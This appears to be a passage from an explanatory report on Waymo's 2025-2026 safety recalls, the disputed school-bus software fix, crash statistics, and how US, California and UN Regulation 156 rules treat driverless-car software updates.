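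Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the collision that led to this recall, in which the car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

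An earlier remedy is also in doubt. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too soon. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. It had finished installing the corrected software in November. A year later, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the known violations had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

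These failures are consistent with the crash statistics, because a fleet can become safer on average while an update fails to correct a particular fault. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year, but Waymo had also put many more cars on the road. The published crash record could not have shown the November problem, since it ends in June and its human benchmark leaves out freeways.

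### Rules on software updates

The United States has no federal driving test that a new software version must pass before a company installs it. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, acts mainly after something has gone wrong. A company that finds a safety defect must report it and describe the remedy, and NHTSA can later investigate whether the remedy worked. In the school-bus case, that investigation began about a year after the update.

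States can add requirements through their permits. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces stricter criteria for showing that a vehicle is ready, broader data reporting and more enforcement tools. The freeway ban effectively requires new proof of safety after a failed update. Waymo may return only after the DMV has reviewed the company's evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Until then, it can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

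The European Union and other members of the United Nations vehicle agreement check updates earlier. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer must have an approved process for managing software updates and must assess before each update whether it affects an approved system. If an update could change whether the vehicle meets the approved requirements, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority before releasing it. The regulation does not itself set a driving test. The assessment is the difficult step for a policy that keeps training on generated attacks, because forgetting can change the policy's behavior in situations the developer did not mean to affect.
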